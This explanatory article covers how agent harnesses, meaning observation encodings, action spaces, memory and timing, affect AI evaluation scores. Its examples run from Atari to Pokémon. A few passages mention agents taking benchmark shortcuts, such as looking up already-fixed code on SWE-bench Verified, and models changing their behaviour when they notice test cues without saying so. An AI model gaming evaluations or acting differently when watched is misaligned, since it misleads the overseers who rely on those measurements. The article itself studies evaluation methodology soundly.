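# How Observation and Action Interfaces Shape What AI Agent Evaluations Measure

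## What an agent evaluation is made of

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. It receives information about an environment, such as a web browser, a code repository or a video game, takes an action, receives the result, and repeats this process until it finishes or hits a limit. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes such evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve problems like debugging software.

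Older tests of language models gave the model a question and graded its answer. Agent tests need more machinery because a language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it cannot click a button or open a file by itself. Another program has to turn the screen into input for the model and turn the model's output into a click. Published scores are usually listed under the model's name, but the design of that program also affects them, sometimes by a lot.

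### The parts

In one possible test, an agent must book the cheapest morning flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a copy of an airline's website. The model is the trained neural network, with fixed weights, that turns input into output. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the website and the database behind it. The task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a success criterion.

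The scorer checks the criterion. It is usually code, but sometimes a second model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but it succeeds only if the database holds a reservation. Evaluators also need to protect the scorer from the agent. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of physical-engineering tasks, the evaluators collect the agent's files when it exits and grade them outside its container (the sealed-off computing environment it worked in), so the agent can never reach the scorer or the reference answers.

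The budget is the limit on steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money. *PLE* allows six hours per run, and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) allows 150 turns. If the scorer gives no partial credit, an agent that would have finished on turn 160 gets zero, the same as one that made no progress. The number of attempts and the rule for combining them can also greatly change the headline score. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

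The remaining part is the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies observations, carries out actions, manages memory and stops the run. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to software testing, where a test harness runs code under controlled conditions and records its behaviour. Machine learning still uses this older sense in "evaluation harness", the program that assigns tasks and collects scores. Here, "harness" means what Anthropic calls an "agent harness", the software that lets a model act.

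Papers define the harness differently. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, includes the runtime that executes the agent's code. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the environment and the success criteria. The second definition is more useful for working out what produced a score, because it separates the environment and the criteria from the software between the model and the environment.

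The interface is the part of the harness through which the model observes and acts. It consists of the observation encoding, which is the form in which the model receives the state of the environment, and the action space, which is the set of actions the model can take.

### One turn of the loop

A turn starts with the environment in some state, which on the airline site includes the page in the browser, any text already in the form, and database rows that no visitor can see. The harness converts some of this into an observation. It might take a screenshot and shrink it, list the clickable elements as text ("button 17: Search"), or pass along the page's source code. Every encoding loses some information. A list of elements may omit the grey shading that marks a sold-out flight, and a small screenshot may blur the prices.

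The harness then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives on that turn: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some portion of the history, and the new observation. A tool is a function that the model can call by name and the harness runs. Instructions vary a great deal between evaluations. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts used in tests of the same general kind of ability. One is about 200 words long and specifies only an output format, while the other is about 2,000 words long and adds worked examples, a planning procedure and a step for revising the plan.

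The model then answers, perhaps with some reasoning followed by a request to click button 17. Nothing happens in the environment until the harness reads the request, checks that the action space permits it, and executes it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a lot can depend on how the harness reads the request. If the format is right except for a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed tool call, while a permissive one repairs the comma and the run continues.

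The action changes the state, for example by loading a new page, and the harness uses the result or error message in the next observation. Before that, the harness must decide how much of the history to include, because the model has access only to what the harness puts back into its context each turn. If the history grows too long to fit, the harness can drop the oldest part, save notes to files and retrieve them on demand, or use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Anthropic engineers have also used full resets, where a fresh context starts from a handover note. A reset removes clutter but also loses anything the note leaves out. Some harnesses also keep the model's private reasoning from earlier turns available to it, a practice known as retained reasoning.

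Finally the harness checks whether to stop. If the model has not declared itself done and some budget remains, the loop begins again.

### The loop in notation

Two papers from October 2026 set this out formally. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the action and updates the state, and one decides when to stop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues split the same work into six. In the simplified version used here, *t* is the turn number, *s* is the state of the environment, *g* is the goal and *m* is the memory that the harness keeps. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", because models and environments may behave differently each time.

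| What happens | Notation | Where the rule sits |
|---|---|---|
| State becomes observation | oₜ = O(sₜ) | Harness |
| Goal, observation and memory become context | cₜ = C(g, oₜ, mₜ) | Harness |
| Model produces output | yₜ ~ M(cₜ) | Model |
| Output becomes a permitted action | aₜ = F(yₜ), with aₜ in the set A | Harness |
| Environment changes | sₜ₊₁ ~ E(sₜ, aₜ) | Environment |
| Harness updates its memory | mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, yₜ) | Harness |

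The observation function O and the action set A are the interface. When the run ends, the scorer assigns a mark, say between 0 and 1. Averaging the expected mark over a set of tasks gives the score

S(M, H, T, B)

for model M, harness H, task set T (which brings its environment and scorer with it) and budget B. There is no S(M). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, accordingly treats benchmark scores as outcomes of a "model-harness pairing".

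If O gives the same observation for two different states, and the goal and memory are also the same, the context is identical and no model can respond to the difference. For example, if a blurred screenshot makes fares of €133 and €138 look alike, and nothing else in the context distinguishes them, the model can only guess between them. A model also cannot take an action that A does not contain.

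A minimal harness, which passes on observations and actions with little added help, removes a lot of outside assistance but still doesn't give a pure model score. A raw screenshot and a mouse pointer are still a choice of O and A, and they suit a model with sharp vision better than one that reads text well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the design choices of any standard harness interact with the properties of the models under test. So if one model in one harness outscores another model in another harness, the gap could come from the models or the harnesses. Separating the two effects takes something like a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness.

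### Capability and propensity

Evaluators use the same loop to measure two different properties of a model, capability and propensity. Capability is what the model can do under given conditions when it tries. Propensity is how often it does something, such as cheat or refuse, when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

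A wrong answer can come from a lack of capability or from a propensity such as risk aversion. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a system maximising its average winnings should take the middle option. An overly cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. The paper therefore models capability and propensity differently. In its equations, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity has an ideal band, with failure on either side of it.

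In a capability evaluation, a low score may only mean that the evaluators set the model up badly. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. In the notation above, elicitation is a search over H and B for a high S, and it also changes M if evaluators use training. Since nobody can try every harness, the best result found is evidence of a lower bound on what the model can do, while a failure is much weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

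Evaluators who try forty prompts on the same tasks and report the best one have partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

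How hard to search depends on the evaluation's purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the context in which the signatories expect people to use the model. The two can require different harnesses. Finding the maximum matters even less in a propensity test. If the aim is to predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, the harness should resemble ordinary use.

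Interfaces can distort both kinds of measurement. On the airline site, if the observation lists flights sorted by price, the model doesn't have to compare them. A tool called "book cheapest flight" does nearly the whole task, so the model only has to pick the tool and fill in the cities. The score may still fairly describe a product that ships with that tool, but it is poor evidence that the model can navigate a website.

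Extra actions can also open shortcuts. If the agent has a command line that can access the airline's database, it could add a reservation directly without using the site. CAISI describes a real case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past faults in open-source software. Agents had internet access so that they could install the packages a task required, but this also gave them access to newer versions of the code in which the faults were already fixed. A capability score then mixes repair work with looking up the answer. A study of cheating, however, needs such a shortcut, because an agent with no way to cheat will show a cheating rate of zero. So will an agent that would cheat but doesn't notice the shortcut.

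Refusals raise a similar attribution problem. Zhu and colleagues note that one provider's safety filter can block a prompt that another provider lets through to the model. Unless the harness records where the block occurred, it may count the block as the model's refusal or as an ordinary failure.

Memory affects propensity as well as capability. An agent told on turn 2 not to spend more than €200 may break the rule on turn 80 because the harness has since dropped the instruction, which looks like disobedience in the transcript. Observations may also reveal that the task is a test, for instance through a passenger named "Test User" or a site with only three flights. The International Network's guidance warns that models may change their behaviour when they encounter such cues, and that they may have noticed the cues without mentioning them.

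### Fifty steps in a row

Agent tasks are long, so they are unusually sensitive to small faults in the interface. Suppose a task needs *n* correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
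| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

A hypothetical model picks the wrong action once in every 100 steps when the screen is clear, so it completes about 60% of 50-step tasks. The harness then shrinks the screenshots to save tokens. In 4 of every 100 steps where the model would otherwise have acted correctly, a label is now illegible and it clicks in the wrong place. Reliability per step falls to 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%, and the success rate drops to about 8%, even though the model hasn't changed. In a test of single clicks, the same defect would lower the success rate by about four percentage points.

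In real runs, agents can often notice a mistake and undo it, so errors reduce success less than this calculation implies. If the agent repaired half its errors, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and its success rate over 50 steps would rise from about 8% to about 28%. The harness also affects how often agents repair errors, since a repair is far more likely after a clear error message than when a page fails to change and no message appears.

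The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An illegible label tends to be on one page and cause errors in every run that passes through it. If all the affected steps fell within a tenth of the tasks, the other nine tenths would still succeed about 60% of the time, and the overall score would stay above 54%. Evaluators cannot tell from the average whether such a fault caused the failures or those tasks were too hard for the model, but they often can by reading the transcripts of the failed runs.

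## Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: matching the machine's interface to a person's

Game researchers ran into the interface problem years before language models could play video games. The agents in this section were neural networks that learned one game at a time, mostly by playing it over and over. They learned through the same interface that evaluators later used to test them. Changing the interface usually meant training a new network, so the model and the harness were even harder to separate than they are now.

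### Atari and the memorised game

The Arcade Learning Environment, a test platform from 2013, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. The agent receives the screen image and moves a simulated joystick. In principle it could act on each of the 60 frames the console draws every second, but most harnesses used frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for *k* frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that *k* was commonly 4 or 5. With *k* = 4, the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Frame skipping speeds up training and makes the game easier to learn, but the agent can't react to anything that happens during a skip.

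Harnesses also had to process the image. The console drew some objects only on every other frame. The slow fade of 1970s televisions hid the flicker, but a single frame could be missing an enemy, so harnesses merged neighbouring frames. They also stacked several recent frames so that the agent could tell which way a ball was moving.

The joystick has nine positions (eight directions and the centre), each with the fire button pressed or not, which makes 18 actions. Many games use only a few of them. Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, uses only up, down and do nothing. When the harness gives an agent this reduced set, the agent doesn't have to discover which of the 18 actions matter.

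The console also had no source of randomness, so every game began in the same state and the same joystick movements always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by finding one good sequence of moves and replaying it, without using the screen.

Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random move to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

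Their remedy was sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the one it executed on the previous frame. This delays a new command by an average of a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that responds to the screen. But an agent that only replays a sequence can't correct for a delay, and one late move can put everything after it out of step with the game. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

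The average scores below compare the Brute with DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of Atari games.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
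| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute scores twice as high as DQN, but with sticky actions it scores less than a quarter as high. Sticky actions also lower the scores of Sarsa(λ), which does not exploit determinism, by nearly a fifth in Asterix and Space Invaders.

Other fixes worked less well than sticky actions. Some evaluators began each game with a random number of idle frames, but the rest of the game was still deterministic, and programs like the Brute still did well. Replacing the player's moves with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can make a careful player fall off a ledge. With sticky actions, a player near a ledge can send "do nothing" a little early and will probably be safe.

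### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019, OpenAI's agent OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

The agent in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) observed about 16,000 values taken straight from the game, such as the health and position of each unit, instead of screen images. The researchers wanted to study strategy more than vision, and drawing every training game as pixels would have multiplied the computation required. The data left out whatever the game hides from human players, but the agent received all the rest at once with each observation, whereas a person has to click on units and move around the map to find it.

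Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent again used frame skipping, acting on every fourth frame. The game also kept running while the network computed its answer. This delay and the frame skipping gave the agent a reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues compare this with 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and add that people probably react more slowly in a real match.

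Hand-written scripts controlled part of the agent's play, including which items to buy, and the agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it won 99.0%.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected objections to the agent's advantages. A Motherboard article called them "basically cheating" and suggested that the agent should learn from the picture on the screen. Mike Cook, an AI researcher, accepted that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but in the matches he saw the agent interrupt spells and combine powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the agent saw more at once than a person did, but didn't think this biased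 the comparison much.

### AlphaStar, before and after

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player runs an economy and can command hundreds of units. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its agent AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. A person sees the game through a camera that shows one part of the map in detail, but this version of AlphaStar saw every visible part at once. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) pointed out that it also played on a single map and as only one of the game's three races.

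DeepMind then changed the agent so that it had to move a camera, and MaNa beat that version in a live match. One game against a player who had already faced AlphaStar is weak evidence that the camera made the difference. According to Canaan and colleagues, the main criticism of AlphaStar was that it was too efficient at controlling many units at once. If it won through unit control that no person could match, its wins don't show much about how good its strategy was.

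*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later DeepMind version with tighter limits. The agent still received a list of units instead of pixels, but the game now hid some details of enemy units outside the camera view, and some actions, such as placing a building, worked only inside it. A monitoring layer allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 a minute. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also had to choose in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

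Under these conditions, which a professional player approved, AlphaStar played anonymously on the official server as all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its interface still differed from a person's in some ways. The agent could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person can.

DeepMind also measured how some of the limits affected performance. The camera lowered it, as did cutting the permitted number of actions. Surprisingly, raising that number lowered it too. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The cap on actions may therefore have partly helped training, so it is hard to treat it as just a handicap.

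### What "the same interface" could mean

Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches. Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness is impossible. They list seven things that could be equal: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychological state and common sense. Most of the dispute over Dota 2 and StarCraft II concerns information, motor limits, time and experience, and equalizing one of these can make it harder to equalize another.

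A person and a program can get different information from the same pixels. The program can measure on the image whether an enemy is within range of a spell, while a person has to estimate it. The person recognises a coin, a spider and a fire, and can guess which one to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. If the designers replace the pixels with a list of objects, the program no longer needs to recognise anything, but it gets exact numbers that people never see.

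Motor limits are just as hard to match. A machine slowed to a person's average reaction time can still have perfect aim. The extreme solution is to make it use a real keyboard with a robot arm, but then it may lose because of the arm. Giving both sides the same time to think doesn't equalise their thinking either, since a computer and a brain do different amounts of work in a quarter of a second. If the designers equalised energy use instead, the two sides would no longer have the same time.

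Human and machine players are least equal in experience. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, processing a batch of about two million frames roughly every two seconds. At 30 frames per second, each batch holds more than 18 hours of play, so in about 18 minutes the agent got through as much play as a professional with 10,000 hours of practice. But the professional also grew up among people, learned to read and played other games. Designers make up for the agent's lack of that background with extra practice or human examples (AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games), and both make the two sides' experience less equal.

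Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a human could meet every condition, but they don't think this makes the matches worthless. Evaluators have to choose the kind of equality that their claim depends on. To show that a machine is the better strategist, they need to strictly limit its speed and precision, but not its practice. To show that it learns as quickly as people do, they need to give both sides equal practice. The human baselines in ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of puzzle games, raise the same issue.

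### Whether the game waits

Response time became a much bigger problem with language models. OpenAI Five reacted in about a quarter of a second, but a large model may take many seconds to choose an action, and by then the situation on the screen has changed.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on ten games, nearly all from the 1990s. The models received raw screen images, basic instructions and a text memory, and the games ran in real time. In a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, three of the games paused while the model generated its next action. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of Lite.

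The average score was about three times higher with pausing because it covered three games instead of ten, not because the models got further. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, and it was the same checkpoint in both versions. That result averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand exactly how far each model got. Averaging those estimates over the three games that appear in both versions gives a fairer comparison:

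| Model | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03% | 2.15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.02% | 2.07% |
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 1.99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.22% | 1.44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.22% | 1.22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.96% | 1.22% |

Only GPT-4o scored much higher with pauses, and almost all of its gain came in Kirby's Dream Land, so these numbers don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that every model did considerably better. Each figure also comes from just one run per game. When they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Kirby's Dream Land five times in real time, it reached the checkpoint in four runs and missed it in one, so luck could explain GPT-4o's gain. On the Game Boy games, the instructions changed along with the pause. Models were told to give a list of button presses of about a quarter of a second each in real time, but a single press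 of about half a second in the paused version.

The researchers also tried the machine's interface themselves, reversing the approach taken with AlphaStar. The human player saw only the latest frame and had to wait at least half a second for each action, but still reached the first checkpoint in both Kirby's Dream Land and Doom II. So the interface didn't make the games impossible. But many models need much longer than half a second, so the check doesn't show that a person could cope with a model's delay.

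These models were so weak at the games that speed hardly mattered, but slowness can hurt newer models, which play better. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) sets 180 tasks in six types of game, with paused, live and accelerated clocks. When the games pause, GPT-6.1-sol beats a faster decision model called Jev in five of the six types. But GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, enough time for OpenAI Five to have made about 140 decisions. In the live version, the game continues during that time with the last button still pressed. This resembles sticky actions, except that the old action persists for that long instead of a few milliseconds.

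In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), pausing raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 20.4% to 31.4% even on tasks that needed no quick reactions but involved scenes that change over time. On tasks that required acting in real time, Luna solved only 29.8% even with pauses. A low live score can therefore reflect slow responses, trouble following movement, or poor decisions, and pausing removes only some of these causes.

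Whether to pause the game depends on what the evaluators want to measure. *GameWorld* (2026) offers pauses so that scores reflect an agent's decisions and not its response speed. Pausing could disturb the game, so *NitroGen* (2026) tested this by replaying recorded human inputs with and without random pauses. The replays drifted from the original after one to three minutes, depending on the type of controls. The drift was the same in both conditions, so the pauses weren't the cause.

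A live clock is closer to real use, but it makes scores depend on the provider's servers as well as the model. The same model could score higher on faster hardware or at a quieter time of day, a problem for any test with a real-time clock, including the PokéAgent Challenge. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) and *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) avoid this by advancing game time with each token a model generates. Long deliberation still uses up game time, but server speed no longer matters. The drawback is that a model that is itself faster at generating tokens gets no credit for it.

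*OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game while the model decides, then runs the game forward by the time the decision took before carrying out the action. GPT-5.5 still had the highest win rate in the two-player games, despite taking about 16 seconds per decision against 4 to 7 for its rivals. Delay mostly narrowed the margins in those games and mattered more in tasks that reward getting a lot done in limited time.

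The harness can also make up for some of a model's slowness. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* ran a quick reactive process alongside a slower planning process, and the combination consistently beat either one alone, although the experiments used only DeepSeek models. Slow responses matter much less in coding and most computer use, because the environment normally stays still until the agent acts (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026).

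## Pokémon: how much of the playing the harness does

Pokémon mostly waits for the next button press, so slow models face little of the time pressure that hurts them in real-time games. The player walks around a map of square tiles, catches creatures and sends them into turn-based battles. To finish the main story, the player has to win eight badges from gym leaders and then beat the champion, which takes a person about 25 hours. This requires reading the screen, finding the way and keeping track of what has happened over thousands of steps. In 2025, language models struggled with all three, so developers built harnesses that helped.

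### Claude and Gemini on livestream

In early 2025 David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then built a similar stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. By mid-April, Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude with less than a third as many actions, and Google employees promoted this as a win. Bradshaw (2025) compared the two set-ups in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* and concluded that the runs couldn't settle the question.

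| | Claude's stream | Gemini's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with grid coordinates and colours marking walkable tiles | Screenshot with more detailed labels on the tiles |
| Text from the game's memory | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Object positions, tile properties, a text minimap |
| Help with movement | A navigator that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | From 14 April, a second copy of Gemini that plans routes |
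| Memory | Summaries and a set of notes | Notepad and map markers |
| Actions by mid-April | About 215,000 | About 68,000 |

Both models read the game's graphics badly, so Bradshaw considered Gemini's labels and minimap a significant advantage. He thought Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. A commenter disagreed because Claude's navigator could reach only tiles already on the screen, so Claude had to work out how to get around a long wall itself. Gemini's pathfinder could plot a route across a whole map if Gemini had already explored it.

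Zhang also changed the harness during the run. He added the pathfinder when Gemini was stuck in the Rocket Hideout, a maze. The prompt told the second copy of Gemini to simulate a breadth-first search, which checks every tile one step away, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. With this help Gemini solved the maze. Its progress came from a series of harnesses, and from Zhang watching where the model got stuck and deciding what to add next, so in the notation used earlier it was not S(M, H, T, B) for any single harness H.

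Zhang said much the same in the stream's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025): "Please don't consider this a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokémon." His reason was that the two models had different tools and received different information. He had built his harness to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. Elicitation of this kind is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't rank the models.

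Gemini's lead may also be explained by a single tree. Claude had to cut it down to progress but couldn't tell it from the trees around it. The retrospective *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) adds that Gemini had memorised from its training data that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side. The lead could therefore reflect better tools, better vision or better recall of a walkthrough, and we can't tell which from the streams.

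### Three models in one harness

In April 2025, an anonymous hobbyist tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with the same harness, starting from a basic one that Hershey had released. The hobbyist described the results in *Research Notes* (2025).

Vision was the worst problem. The game begins in a bedroom with a staircase in one corner. All three models usually headed straight for the bed or a plant, identified it as the stairs, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones by chance. They mistook people for objects and open ground for buildings. The harness coloured obstacles red and walkable tiles cyan. The models did far worse without the colours, but even with them they tried to walk through red tiles. Asked to draw a text map of its surroundings in a forest, Claude drew an almost solid block of trees.

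The models had problems besides poor vision. When the author replaced the screenshot with an exact map of obstacles from the game's memory, they still couldn't produce a usable map for navigation. They also held on to mistakes. o3 noted the wrong position for some items in a laboratory and searched there for hundreds of actions, although the screen clearly showed that the items weren't there. o3 was the best of the three at using its earlier context, but in this case that prolonged the error. Claude was more likely to notice that its earlier statements made no sense.

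Even here the harness differed slightly between models. Claude received the game's text in about seven separate pieces along with the result of each action. Gemini needed the text joined into one block to process the screenshot reliably, and o3 needed the text in a separate message. Using one format for all three would have favoured whichever model it suited.

In the end, the author was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness. The trials were informal and had no success rates. They cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, and the harness changed frequently during them. They can't rule out a real difference between the models, but they show that Gemini's large lead on the streams did not clearly carry over. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* (2025), the released version of the harness, later gained a tool that walks to any known place on the map, which helped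 only somewhat.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

By early 2026 several models had finished Pokémon games, but their results were reported in different units. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Blue, and GPT-5 took 6,470 steps to finish Red. To make such runs comparable, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes each system along five dimensions: state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. State representation means the observation encoding, which ranges from bare frames to data read from the game's memory. Feedback is any mechanism that checks how actions turned out and prompts a change of plan, and fine-tuning is extra training for the game.

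The speedrunning track uses Pokémon Emerald, from the start of the game to the first gym badge, with 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. An average human player takes about 82 minutes and a top speedrunner 18.

Leading models completed roughly 0% of this route without a harness, which here means added modules for perception, memory, planning and action. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations.

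Karten and colleagues also tried three harnesses built for programming: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Agents in these harnesses lost track of their progress in the game, even though they ran the same models that succeeded in the challenge's own harness. They also had a pathfinder and the same map, team and inventory data as the successful harness, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Karten and colleagues attribute it to weak long-term memory and plans that lacked detail. The successful harness also had separate sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether an objective was complete. Because the harnesses differed in all these ways at once, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

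In the challenge's own harness, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of five models, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, but Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions. Among the 22 teams in the accompanying competition, the fastest agent also didn't use the fewest actions. The winner, Heatz, had a language model write scripts for each stage of the route and then trained small neural networks to imitate and improve on them. Its agent finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 actions. A team called Deepest, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a pathfinder and a written guide to the game, came fifth on time at just over two hours but used 649 actions, the fewest of any team. Heatz's agent spent about 1.5 seconds per action and Deepest's about 11.5.

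Which of these played better depends on how much delay matters and on how actions are counted. The challenge counts each output as one action, however many button presses it contains, so an agent that sends a whole sequence at once looks more efficient than one that presses a single button and checks the screen.

The challenge's other track, which is battle-only, gives a cleaner measure of what a harness can add to one model. The harness turns the battle into structured text and can search a few moves ahead, with the model evaluating the resulting positions. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, has an expected win rate of 29% against a random opponent without this harness and 53% with it. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, scores 71%. The harness thus closes more than half of the gap between the two models without changing either one.

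### A harness the model writes for itself

A harness contains its builder's knowledge of the game, and that knowledge affects the score. In Zhang's later runs, Gemini did some of the building itself, writing its own tools and sub-agents as it played. This didn't always help. In one run, Gemini wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu and noted in its memory that it must trust the tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns.

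Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, automated this work. The agent starts with a screenshot, a text map and the buttons. At regular intervals, a second process running the same model reads the recent history and looks for problems such as walking in circles or failed tool calls. It then rewrites the instructions, adds or repairs sub-agents and reusable routines, and updates the memory. The agent continues with the new harness without restarting the game.

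The researchers compared this with a fixed minimal harness in three versions of Gemini 3. Each run of Emerald lasted 24 hours, and the 31 milestones went as far as the third gym. The figures below are median shares of milestones reached, with the cost of using the model:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% ($215) | 100% ($130) |
| Flash | 77% ($30) | 80% ($42), starting from an earlier run's harness |
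| Flash-Lite | 20% ($11) | 3–13% (similar or higher cost) |

This small crossed design shows that the value of a harness depends on the model using it. With the self-built harness, Pro's cost fell by about 40%. Flash gained little, and its results varied widely between runs. Flash-Lite did worse with the harness than without it, presumably because a model that plays badly also writes bad tools. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could therefore conclude that the harness helps or that it hurts, depending on the model they chose.

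On both Red and Emerald, the self-built harness also closed most of the gap in button presses between the minimal harness and the one experts built by hand, counting each press in a sequence separately. Early in the run, its pathfinding routines produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%. The expert harness kept its advantage in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in battles that needed planning over several turns.

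The 98% for Pro in a minimal harness and the roughly 0% for models without a harness in the PokéAgent Challenge come from the same game but different conditions. The minimal harness included a text map from the game's memory, which marked walls, people and walkable tiles and showed a few tiles beyond the edge of the screen. This map did much of the work that the models in *Research Notes* had failed at. The game also moved forward by a fixed 120 frames per step, so models were not penalized for thinking slowly. The models may have been newer as well. Evaluators can therefore report results for a "bare" model under very different conditions.

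### Finishing the game from screenshots

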